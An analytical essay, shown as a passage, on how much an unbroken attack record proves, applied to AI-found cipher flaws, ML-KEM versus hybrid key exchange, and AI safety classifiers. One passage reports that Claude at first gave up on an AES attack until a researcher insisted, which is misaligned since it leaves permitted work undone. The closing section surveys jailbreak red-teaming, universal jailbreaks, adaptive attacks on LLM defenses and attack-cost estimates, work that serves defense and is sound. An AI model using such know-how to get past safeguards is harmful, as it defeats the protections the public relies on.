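| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2013 | 2^98 message pairs and 2^86 work | under 2^30 messages, under an hour |
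| HAWK-256, full | 2022 | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |

Some of these claims are much better supported than others. If an attack can be run to the end, anyone can check that it recovers the key. The HAWK attack recovered the key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), though its target, HAWK-256, was a deliberately small challenge version. The AES attack is only theoretical, because it needs 2^105 messages encrypted under the victim's key. Claude developed it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) describes it as an incremental improvement that leaves the full cipher unaffected. Anthropic described its Serpent and LEA results as preliminary, and MiniMax's figures come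 from the company itself.

The ages in the table also overstate how much human review these designs survived. Blender left the SHA-3 competition in the first round, and few people had a reason to attack it afterwards. Most of its 18 years therefore added little to d.

The evidence on software is similar. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, but did not say how old they were. MiniMax found that the official code for DRS, a signature scheme submitted to NIST in 2017, had one "&" where it needed two, which let its model forge signatures in under a second. The error had gone unreported for about nine years, though NIST had dropped DRS after one round.

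The NSA generated standard elliptic curves from starting values whose origin it never explained, and for more than 25 years people suspected a hidden weakness. TechRadar's *What AI mostly brings is persistence* reported that a Claude model traced five of these values in under 30 minutes and found nothing suspicious. Knowing where the values came from removes one reason for distrust, but the curves could still have other weaknesses.

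The AES work suggests that a long record can also mislead by discouraging new attempts to find attacks. In early runs Claude gave up on the problem, and one of its messages described AES as "the most-studied block cipher in existence". It looked for new ideas only after a researcher insisted. Human experts can reason the same way. If a famous cipher's reputation discourages people from looking for attacks, the later years of its record are weaker evidence of security than the early ones.

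### Whether past years measure the scrutiny to come

A new attacker raises the chance that any flaw in a cipher will soon be found, most of all for designs that few people have studied. It does not make a sound cipher breakable. The two competition survivors from the previous section had probabilities of 8% and 39% of being breakable. Suppose an AI search has an even chance of finding any flaw that people missed. It then has about a 4% chance of breaking the first design and a 20% chance of breaking the second. If it finds nothing, the probabilities that they are breakable fall to about 4% and 24%.

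So a forecast for next year based on past years, such as Laplace's 3.7% for AES, has lost much of its justification. An estimate of whether a design is breakable at all is less affected, because the past work still took place. That estimate should change only if AI results show that human scrutiny was less thorough than people thought. The HAWK result is one example, but it is relevant mainly to other young public-key schemes and has little bearing on AES.

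The cryptographer Matthew Green makes a similar distinction in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*. He expects that more machine time will not suddenly break symmetric ciphers, which designers deliberately make messy and hard to untangle. Public-key systems need a neat mathematical structure, and he thinks too few people have studied the handful of available structures, including the one behind RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

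Green also observes that the HAWK attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. If that is all AI systems can do, they threaten designs that have received little attention, but not those that can only be broken with a new idea. The SIKE attack doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it relied mainly on an old theorem from another field. A system that has learned both fields might be unusually good at making such connections, but none of the results from July settles whether it is.

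Nobody can yet assign a reliable d to an AI search that finds nothing. Anthropic published its strongest attacks but did not count the designs on which Claude failed. The benchmark CryptanalysisBench could help, because it includes 135 publicly reviewed candidates with no known practical attack. Researchers could run a model on all of them, report every outcome, and estimate how many flaws the model misses by seeing which designs others later break. The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that attempts by the best AI models are the only thing that would increase trust in cryptography. Such attempts would increase trust, but how much depends on how many flaws the models miss.

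### The case for trusting old records

SIKE, Rainbow and MD5 are famous because they failed, whereas another year without a break of AES isn't news. A list of late breaks therefore can't show how often they happen. Even the failure rates among competition candidates are for new designs, most of which no one had deployed.

Aumasson argued in 2011 that most successful cryptanalysis happens before anyone relies on a design. Of 56 published SHA-3 submissions, researchers had broken 14 with attacks they actually ran, 3 with attacks that were close to practical, and another 14 with attacks that needed far too much computation to run. People who look only at the designs in use miss these early failures. But the same testing is also a good reason to trust the designs that survive it.

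Aumasson also sorted 17 well-known ciphers and hash functions by the attacks on them. Three had attacks with serious practical effects: DES, MD5 and A5/1, which encrypted mobile phone calls. DES was in this group only because of its short key. Six had low-impact attacks, and he listed the other eight as unattacked. At least one of these last 14 has failed since, when researchers produced a collision for the hash function SHA-1 in 2017. That is 7% in 15 years, from a small list that Aumasson chose himself. SHA-1 was among the six with low-impact attacks, so there had been some warning.

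The two most important records, those of AES and RSA, are still unbroken. No one has published a practical attack on the full AES cipher in 28 years. RSA dates from the 1970s, and with keys of 2,048 bits or more it has withstood every known attack on ordinary computers. A large quantum computer would break RSA, but people have known that since the 1990s, and it is why NIST began looking for replacements.

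Warning signs are also easier to recognize after a design has been broken. Bernstein says that public attacks usually begin when an expert notices a dangerous structure that resembles something already broken. But he also says that a chain of analogies can connect almost any cryptographic function to a broken one, and that rival designers would have a motive to make such connections. Suppose 90% of designs that later fail had attracted a serious warning, as had 50% of sound designs. If a design had a 25% chance of being breakable, a warning would raise that chance to only 37.5%, which justifies a closer look but is rarely enough to reject the design.

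### Erosion and collapse

Some designs lose strength over time. Factoring records have risen over decades, and RSA's users have responded with longer keys. HAWK weakened in the same way, but in a large step that halved its security. Doubling its key size would restore the original security level but remove most of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

Castryck and Decru broke SIKE, whose designers offered four key sizes meant to range in strength from AES-128 to AES-256. The table gives the time their first program took to break each size on one core.

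| Version | NIST security level | Time to recover a key |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

Going from the smallest size to the largest should have made an attack about 2^128 times harder, but it made this one only 20 times harder. Bernstein reports that a later program broke the largest size in 11 seconds. No practical increase in key length could have made the design secure.

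MD5 shows both patterns. Its collision resistance collapsed, but the best attack Aumasson listed for finding an input that matches a given output took 2^123.4 steps, not far below the 2^128 that a sound function would require.

A scheme can be broken suddenly even if attacks on it have not improved for years. Before SIKE was broken in July 2022, its record looked steadier than that of AES, because the best general attack had stayed at p^(1/4) steps while attacks on shortened versions of AES kept improving. A better reason than a steady record to expect AES to weaken gradually is that several different families of attack have all stalled well short of the full cipher, which also has no neat structure that an attacker could exploit with a single theorem.

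Extra rounds and longer keys protect a cipher against attacks that improve gradually. If an attack breaks the system outright, users need a second system that does not share the flaw, or a way to switch quickly. After Anthropic's lattice results, a group of cryptographers recommended both, and encouraged "hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematical foundations", which force an attacker to break every part. A quick switch protects future messages but not those an opponent has already stored.

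## A worked judgement: lattice encryption in 2026

A large enough quantum computer would break elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key method that most web connections use to agree on a secret key. NIST's replacement is ML-KEM, a lattice-based encryption standard published in August 2024. Engineers can use ML-KEM alone or in a hybrid with elliptic curves, which combines the two keys so that an attacker must recover both. In 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, argued over whether to publish a specification for ML-KEM alone.

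### What ML-KEM assumes

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM depends on a version of the learning-with-errors problem (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The attacker sees a table of numbers A and a list b, where

b = As + e (mod q)

Here s is a secret list of n numbers, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Anyone could find s with school algebra if there were no errors. Because of the errors, the attacker has to find the lattice point nearest to b, and the best known methods take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

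A full table A would make the keys very large. ML-KEM instead builds A from blocks of 256 by 256 numbers. Each column in a block is a shifted copy of the one before, with one sign changed, so 256 numbers determine all 65,536. CRYPTREC (2026), a Japanese government project that evaluates cryptography, describes the resulting problem, Module-LWE, as a structured variant of LWE. The three versions of the standard, ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024, are named after their values of n.

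The claim to judge is that someone who records an ML-KEM key exchange cannot recover the key with less work than an AES key search takes. For ML-KEM-512, the benchmark is a key search on AES-128, which takes 2^143 gates.

### Which record to count

Cryptanalysts have had 21 years to attack LWE and about 14 to attack module versions of it. Kyber, the competition candidate that became ML-KEM, appeared nine years ago, and the final standard is two years old. From these ages, Laplace's rule gives chances of about 4%, 6%, 9% and 25%, respectively, that a break appears next year. All four figures are for the same standard, so a supporter and a critic can each choose the one that suits their case.

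It makes more sense to ask which parts would have to fail for ML-KEM to fail, and how well people have tested each one. The table counts only attacks that someone could run in practice, because those matter to users.

| What could fail | Prior (q) | d | Breakable, given the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| LWE at these sizes | 10% | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| The block structure | 10% | 0.75 | 2.7% |
| ML-KEM's own design | 5% | 0.8 | 1.0% |

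All the priors and detection probabilities here are guesses. ML-KEM is sound only if all three parts are, so if the parts are independent, it has a 4.8% chance of being breakable. An assessor who considers only LWE's record of withstanding attack gets 1.1%. Doubling all three priors raises the 4.8% to about 10%.

The block structure has the lowest d because of its history. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) describes Craig Gentry's celebrated 2009 system for computing on encrypted data. The standard version of that system used ideal lattices, which correspond to a single block, and a quantum computer could break it efficiently. Kyber's direct predecessor, NewHope, also used a single block, but Kyber's designers switched to several, citing progress in attacks on the simpler structure. Nobody has extended those attacks to ML-KEM, and it is not clear that they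 threaten NewHope either. But the early attacks on SIDH's extra points were a similar warning.

Supporters of ML-KEM point to a theorem that anyone who can solve random cases of Module-LWE can also solve the hardest cases of a related lattice problem. Bernstein replies that the theorem covers only much larger systems. In 2021 the lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert highlighted a claim that n = 1,460 was enough for LWE without blocks. Joel Gärtner showed in 2023 that this figure came from a mistake. His own complete proof still needs n to be well above 10,000, while ML-KEM's largest n is 1,024. The theorems also usually assume a secret drawn evenly from all possible values, but practical schemes use small secrets. *On the Hardness of Module Learning with Errors with Short Distributions* narrows this gap but does not close it. The theorems are a reason to think that LWE is a sensible kind of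 problem, but they don't show that ML-KEM's sizes are large enough.

The last row covers what ML-KEM adds to Module-LWE. The theorem connecting the two is loose, so ML-KEM could be many bits weaker than Module-LWE. Bernstein exploited a simpler gap of this kind in FrodoKEM, a lattice system without blocks that its designers presented as conservative. If people send 2^40 ciphertexts (about a trillion) to one FrodoKEM key of the smallest size, an attack feasible today can decrypt one of them. The designers have since revised the system, and nobody has published a similar attack on ML-KEM. ML-KEM also decrypts a message incorrectly with a probability between 2^−174 and 2^−139, depending on the version. CRYPTREC judged this harmless if programmers implement the standard correctly.

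### A steady loss of bits

According to Bernstein, a 2010 paper proposed lattices with n = 256 and estimated that an attack would take "about 2^150 operations". Many later papers each cut a few bits from that estimate, and n = 256 is now far below that level. Kyber's designers estimated almost the same figure, 2^151 gates, for n = 512. The comparison is rough because the two designs differ in other ways and their designers counted work differently, but it suggests that lattice designers had to double n within about a decade to claim the same level of security.

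The Kyber team allowed for an error of up to a factor of 2^16 in either direction, so its range started at 2^135, below the 2^143 target. Bernstein's paper on selection risks cites a simple later improvement that removes almost 10 bits, which would lower the central estimate to roughly 2^141. It also cites papers from October and December 2025 that each claim to save a few more bits.

Cryptographers had usually estimated the security of Module-LWE by treating it as ordinary LWE. In the preprint *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE*, Ogilvie (2026) found that the structure of the blocks makes some attacks easier. Each column of a block is a shifted copy of its neighbor, so an attacker can shift b as well and get a new puzzle with the same A and a shifted secret. This helps with attacks that guess part of the secret after heavy computation that depends only on A. The attacker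 can do that computation once, make many puzzles from one public key, and succeed if any of them has an easy secret to guess. Ogilvie estimates that this saves the attacker 2 to 3 bits of work against ML-KEM, and up to 15 bits against some systems for computing on encrypted data.

ML-KEM-512 may therefore already be broken by the definition used here, though nobody knows for certain. Yet no one could run the attack. An estimate based on the price of bitcoin-mining equipment put 2^143 gates at 2^64 dollars. At that rate, even 2^135 gates would cost 2^56 dollars, or about 72 quadrillion, and the memory these attacks need would add to that cost.

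Users can deal with this kind of erosion, though not with a collapse like SIKE's, by choosing ML-KEM-768 or ML-KEM-1024.

### Quantum algorithms that did not work

In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that he claimed would solve LWE in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps would grow only as a fixed power of n. Other researchers found a flaw in its ninth step, and he withdrew the claim within days. Zhang (2025), in *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms*, claimed to have a replacement for the faulty part. Apon (2025), in *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*, replied that the proposal rested on a misunderstanding of basic quantum mechanics. Zhang posted a revised version in January 2026.

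In August, Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm led to the quantum method for factoring, posted a more serious claim in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026). The problem gives a quantum computer many pairs of numbers in superposition, and the two numbers in every pair differ by the same secret. Regev had shown two decades earlier that an efficient solution would also solve some lattice problems. *Module Learning With Errors and Structured Extrapolated Dihedral Cosets* (Wen and Zheng, 2026) had recently connected Module-LWE to a structured version of the problem, so Simon's claim seemed more directly relevant to ML-KEM than earlier ones.

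Simon's claim stood for twelve days before Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved, in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, that the algorithm cannot work, however one analyzes it. Each quantum sample comes with a numerical label, and the algorithm effectively uses only the leading third of the label's digits, which reveal almost nothing about the secret. They also published a version of the proof that a computer can check. The consultant Marin Ivezic reports in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) that Simon revised his paper in October, and that Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their result.

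The 2025 HAWK paper contained a correct partial result that attackers later used, but neither Chen's nor Simon's claim produced a working attack on ML-KEM. These two claims are mainly evidence that capable people are looking for quantum attacks and that others check their work quickly, so they raise d somewhat. Anthropic's lattice result of November 2026 should count for more than either claim if it proves correct.

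A d of 0.9 for LWE may still be too high for quantum attacks, because NIST's competition gave researchers little reason to look for them. With a d of 0.5, the first row of the table rises from 1.1% to 5.3%, and the total from 4.8% to 8.8%.

### The dispute at the IETF

The disputed specification adds ML-KEM alone to TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections. Its author, Connolly (2026), lists the reasons for wanting it: regulations that require it, smaller keys, less computation and simplicity. Salowey (2026), who co-chairs the TLS working group, opened the final round of the debate in June with the message *WG Last Call*, adding that three other standards bodies, including the one for mobile networks, wanted a stable document to refer to. *WG Last Call* also notes that the group had already agreed to mark a hybrid as recommended, and that ML-KEM alone would not get that mark.

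One supporter, whom Bernstein quotes without naming, did not consider the risk severe. He knew of no attack that exploited ML-KEM's block structure to do better than general lattice methods. Bernstein points out that Ogilvie's paper had contradicted this four months earlier. A saving of 2 or 3 bits barely weakens the supporter's practical point, but it shows how quickly a statement about known attacks can go out of date.

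Bernstein (2026), in a formal objection to the working group, argued mainly that ML-KEM's code is new and new code has bugs. Kyber's reference software has already needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks, and most other ML-KEM libraries have needed some too. Keeping the elliptic-curve layer protects users against such bugs and against a mathematical break of ML-KEM, with overhead he considers negligible. Bernstein designed the elliptic curve in the recommended hybrid, so he has a stake in the outcome.

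The figures support him on overhead. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Lee (2026) puts it at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing, and an ML-KEM-768 public key already takes 1,184 bytes. Some supporters were more concerned about labor. One said that companies adopting hybrids would later need a second large engineering effort to remove the elliptic curves.

Viktor Dukhovni argued in a reply to Lee that the reasons for preferring a hybrid are reasons for choosing one, but do not show that the IETF should refuse to publish the alternative. That is logically right, but Bernstein answers that buyers treat any IETF document as an endorsement.

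The US National Security Agency (NSA) played a large part in the dispute. Bernstein quotes an NSA employee who wrote that the agency was looking for products that support standalone ML-KEM-1024. He contrasts this with an official NSA document, which says that hybrids "may be allowed or required" for reasons such as protocol standards. Both quotations come from an opponent. They are consistent with each other, since an agency can prefer one option and tolerate the other. Using ML-KEM's largest size leaves a wide margin for gradual improvements in attacks, but using it alone leaves no other protection if ML-KEM is broken. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has for years recommended combining post-quantum key exchange with an established method.

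On 19 July the chairs declared "rough consensus" in favor of publishing. At the IETF, chairs judge rough consensus themselves rather than counting votes. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, Salowey declined to release any further analysis. Ivezic considers the decision defensible, but not the way the chairs counted support.

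The IESG, the IETF's steering group, then invited final comments until 13 August in its *Last Call* (2026). It was considering the document as "Informational", a category below the standards track. Kwiatkowski and Stebila's *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (2026) put the hybrids on the standards track that same month.

### The arithmetic of a hybrid

Suppose that ML-KEM has a 5% chance of failing while the data still matters, and that elliptic curves have a 20% chance, almost all of it from quantum computers. A hybrid of the two fails only if both fail, which has probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% if the failures are independent. If a quantum computer has broken the elliptic curves, the hybrid's chance of failing is 5%, the same as for ML-KEM alone.

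Independence is doubtful here, because some attacks on ML-KEM might need a quantum computer, and a machine able to run them could almost certainly break elliptic curves too. Simon's algorithm would have been such an attack if it had worked. Suppose 2 of the 5 percentage points are for attacks that need a quantum computer. ML-KEM alone then fails with probability 3% + 0.20 × 2% = 3.4%, and the hybrid with probability 0.20 × 5% = 1%. If all 5 points are for quantum attacks, both options fail with probability 1% and the hybrid adds no security.

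Software flaws change the figures more. Suppose ML-KEM's code has a 10% chance of a severe flaw, and that one such flaw in five lets an attacker take over the whole program and so defeat both layers. Ivezic reports in *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026) that Bernstein assumed the one-in-five figure for ML-DSA, a related signature standard. Ivezic also reports Valsorda's opposing view that secure code is much easier to write for both standards than for the older systems, which would make the 10% figure too high.

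| Assumptions | ML-KEM alone fails | Hybrid fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chances of 5% and 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Elliptic curves certainly broken | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of the 5 points need a quantum computer | 3.4% | 1% |
| All 5 points need a quantum computer | 1% | 1% |
| First row, plus the software flaws | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The 5% comes from the guesses in the earlier table, rounded up. The 20% is also a judgment, and it depends heavily on how long the data must stay secret. In 2023 Bernstein gave 2029 as his median estimate for the first secret quantum attacks. Someone who agrees with him and is protecting data beyond that year should use at least 50%, which raises the hybrid's figure in the first row to 2.5%. The size of the extra message has been measured, and the dates and published attack estimates are on record, but none of them determines these probabilities.

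The hybrid is still the better choice for almost anyone who is free to make it. It never does worse in the table, and the extra 32 bytes are worth adding if ML-KEM has even a small chance of failing to an ordinary attack or a software flaw. A contractor whose customer insists on ML-KEM alone has a good commercial reason to supply it, but that reason has no bearing on whether ML-KEM is secure.

For files that must stay secret until 2060, elliptic curves may contribute nothing by the end, so a post-quantum system with different mathematics is a more useful partner for ML-KEM. Two candidates are McEliece's system and HQC, which NIST selected in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM. Both use error-correcting codes. If the partner has a 10% chance of failing independently, the remaining 5% risk falls to 0.5%. Brown recommends this layering for highly sensitive data. It would also have protected against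 an attack like Simon's, provided the same quantum computer could not also break the codes.

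## When an unbroken record supports a claim about AI safeguards

Companies that sell access to AI models add safeguards to stop people from getting harmful help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. An input that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry, so someone who finds one can get answers to a long series of questions.

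Companies test safeguards much as cryptographers test ciphers. They invite people to attack them, which is known as red teaming, and if nobody succeeds, they count that as evidence that the safeguard works. How much it is worth depends on five conditions:

1. The safeguard in use is the one that people attacked.
2. The testers knew what would count as a break before they started.
3. They had at least the access, time and motive of real attackers.
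4. If someone had succeeded, the success would have become known.
5. The assessor knows how similar safeguards have fared.

### How often similar defenses have failed

Attackers have broken at least 48% of the designs in NIST's first post-quantum competition. The known-failure rates for AI defenses are much higher.

The oldest figures are for image-recognition programs, which an attacker can fool with tiny changes to a picture. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues defeated all 13 published defenses they examined. They had chosen the 13 as instructive examples, so the 100% success rate is not a fair estimate for all defenses. But many of the designers had tried to attack their own defenses and missed the attacks that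 succeeded, which is consistent with Schneier's law. Carlini wrote in a blog post that year that recent papers included long arguments that their defenses avoided a flaw known from the 2018 defenses, but that every one of those newer defenses had it.

Defenses for language models have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, and found none robust. Attacks designed for the particular defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the papers that introduced the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defenses let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection but more than 95% of those adapted to them. The researchers also ran a contest with over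 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of these two defenses and 178 on the other.

The original near-zero figures mostly came from fixed lists of old attacks or from automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defense. Such tests have a close to zero probability of detecting the attacks that matter. The same caution applies to some company figures. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model clearly resists those attacks better, but the percentage does not measure how long it would take to find a new jailbreak.

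Nasr and colleagues chose their 12 defenses to cover different techniques and tested each separately, whereas companies usually combine several. Commercial systems have failed too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for the leading companies, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, The Decoder reported.

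When almost every safeguard has a universal jailbreak, a clean record does little to show that a new one has none. Suppose an assessor gives a new safeguard a 1% chance of having no universal jailbreak, and expects its testers to find one 90% of the time if it exists. After a clean test, the probability that the safeguard is breakable is still 91%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. It is more useful to ask how much effort a jailbreak takes.

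### A prototype, a public trial and a successor

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of a single kind of safeguard. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month bounty program for a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make the model answer ten harmful questions. About 183 people actively took part and submitted 113 reports. No report contained a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

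The company's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is at the cautious end of its estimate. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from usage logs and adjusted it using the testers' own reports of their hours. They warn that relying on these reports may make the total too high.

However, nobody could have sold the prototype as a product, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The company then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The bounty testers had never attacked this version, so their hours without a successful attack were evidence of its security only to the extent that it resembled the prototype.

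In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The safeguard held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with what Anthropic considered a borderline case. These successes came within two weeks of the paper's publication and showed that the prototype's record was not proof that the method could not be broken.

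Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the trial, so all 3,700 hours are evidence about one system. Safeguards in commercial use change often. AES has kept the same specification since 1998, but by January 2026, less than a year after its public trial, Anthropic had described three newer classifier designs. Companies have good reason to make changes. Anthropic points out that in practice it could watch for suspicious users and fix a weakness quickly, which the rules of the trial prevented. But after each change, the old test results apply only in part, as with the repaired signature schemes in NIST's second competition. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version held up.

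### What the testers counted as a break

Anthropic set its criterion for success in advance, which made it harder to explain away a failure afterwards. But the criterion was demanding for attackers, and the programmer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

The detailed results support him. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Four reports answered even the hardest question, and more than 30 answered the easiest. Testers who pooled their reports could therefore have answered all ten questions at that standard, although no single report did. Sharma and colleagues did combine reports from the same person. The best tester answered six questions by a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

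Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a person without training needs reliable help with many steps and cannot tell which answers are wrong. That reasoning is plausible for a lone amateur but less so for a group that includes a chemist. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the best-scoring answers exploited weaknesses in the grading and were much less useful than their scores suggested. This makes the partial successes less alarming, but it also means that some of the 4,720 hours went into beating the grader instead of the safeguard, and those hours provide little evidence of how hard the safeguard is to defeat.

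One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it, and did not count it as a classifier failure. Someone deciding whether the whole system is safe to use should still count the mistake, just as they should count timing attacks when judging a system that uses AES.

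### Who did the testing

The testers had some advantages over criminals. Anthropic told them how the system worked and which of their answers had passed. In the public trial an automatic grader judged answers immediately, whereas a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to learn whether they were correct.

The testers had limited time and money. The central estimate is about 26 hours per active tester, and participants in the public trial averaged 11 hours. Some presumably worked much longer, but few can have spent months on it. The bounty program paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, far below the $125 an hour that Schneier gave in 1998 for a good cryptanalyst. Anthropic also chose participants partly for their ethical judgment, so the program could not include the malicious attackers it was meant to represent.

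Later results show how much the choice of testers matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs, starting with an updated version of the one from 2025. A weakness was "high-risk" if exploiting it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty program |
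|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows no universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty program alone, or had left out the footnote, readers would have believed that the two-stage version was unbroken.

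The final version has the lowest rate of high-risk weaknesses, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, but it received far fewer attempts than the earlier design. If it were no better than that design, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 32% chance of producing none. The chance of finding at most one high-risk weakness would be 12%. These figures are rough because the testers, questions and payments changed between designs and the attempts were not independent. The tests are too small to establish that the final version is the strongest of the four, though it may well be.

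A company can disclose every failure it knows about and still miss attacks that outsiders keep secret. Anthropic's bounties gave honest testers a reason to come forward, and its February trial paid $55,000 to the four people who finished. But someone who wants to build a weapon would have to reveal their method to claim the prize. Grading errors can also hide successes, though Anthropic found that regrading would have changed the result for only 0.26% of submissions in the February trial.

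### What 3,000 clean hours imply

Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours attacking an unchanged safeguard and find no universal jailbreak, and that attackers and testers are equally skilled and make discoveries at a constant but unknown rate. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software that has never failed, t0 / (t0 + t), then gives the chance that the safeguard survives another t hours of attack, where t0 is the 3,000 hours of testing. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The last column of the table uses that limit.

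| Attacker's time | Chance of finding a universal jailbreak | Chance if the rate is at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 3,000 hours | 50% | 95% |
| 30,000 hours | 91% | almost 100% |

An attacker with 300 hours, or about two months of full-time work, will probably fail, so the test is useful evidence that the safeguards would hold against lone amateurs and small groups. It gives no such assurance against an attacker with 30,000 hours, which is 15 people working for a year and well within a government's means. The testers stopped at a tenth of that effort, and the 91% figure comes almost entirely from the formula's assumptions, so it does not show that such an attacker would succeed. The figure is too high if easy weaknesses tend to turn up first, and it may be too low if someone invents a new kind of attack.

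The prototype went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. If the system in the public trial was equally strong, the same formula gives a 55% chance of one in the trial's 3,700 hours. One attacker succeeded, which is about what an assessor should have expected.

The result depends heavily on the attacker's skill. If an attacker accomplishes ten times as much per hour as the average tester, 300 hours of their work equal 3,000 hours of average testing, and the chance of success rises from 9% to 50%. An attacker who accomplishes a tenth as much has a 1% chance. Many short efforts may also be less effective than one long one. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues report, the only universal jailbreak for the second design took its finder 100 hours. A hundred people who each gave up after 26 hours might never have found it, despite spending 2,600 hours in total.

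AISI avoids some of these problems by measuring how long its own experts take to get past safeguards. They needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later. This is good evidence that the better safeguards had become harder to defeat. But the improvement was uneven: AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems, and that requests outside biology were often much easier to get answered. More capable models were not noticeably more resistant, and AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their defenses.

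Using a known jailbreak can take far less time than discovering one. AISI's tester succeeded in ten minutes because the weakness was already public. If one person spends 3,000 hours finding a jailbreak and posts it online, everyone else can use it in minutes until the company fixes it. When attackers share their discoveries, their effort should therefore be measured by the total time they all spend. For example, a hundred people who each try for 30 hours spend as much time in total as a 3,000-hour test.

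### Putting a price on a break

As automated tools do more of the searching, money may become a better measure of search effort than hours. The research organization FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models using its own toolkit, which automatically combines known techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

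FAR.AI describes the higher figure as "not a certificate of safety", and the testing of GPT-5.6 supports that warning. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarized OpenAI's documentation, AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. A few hours of an expert's time cost far less than $14,000. Before releasing the model, OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI had reported, which may explain part of the difference. FAR.AI's figure is also for an attacker who puts in little effort of their own, and it found that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

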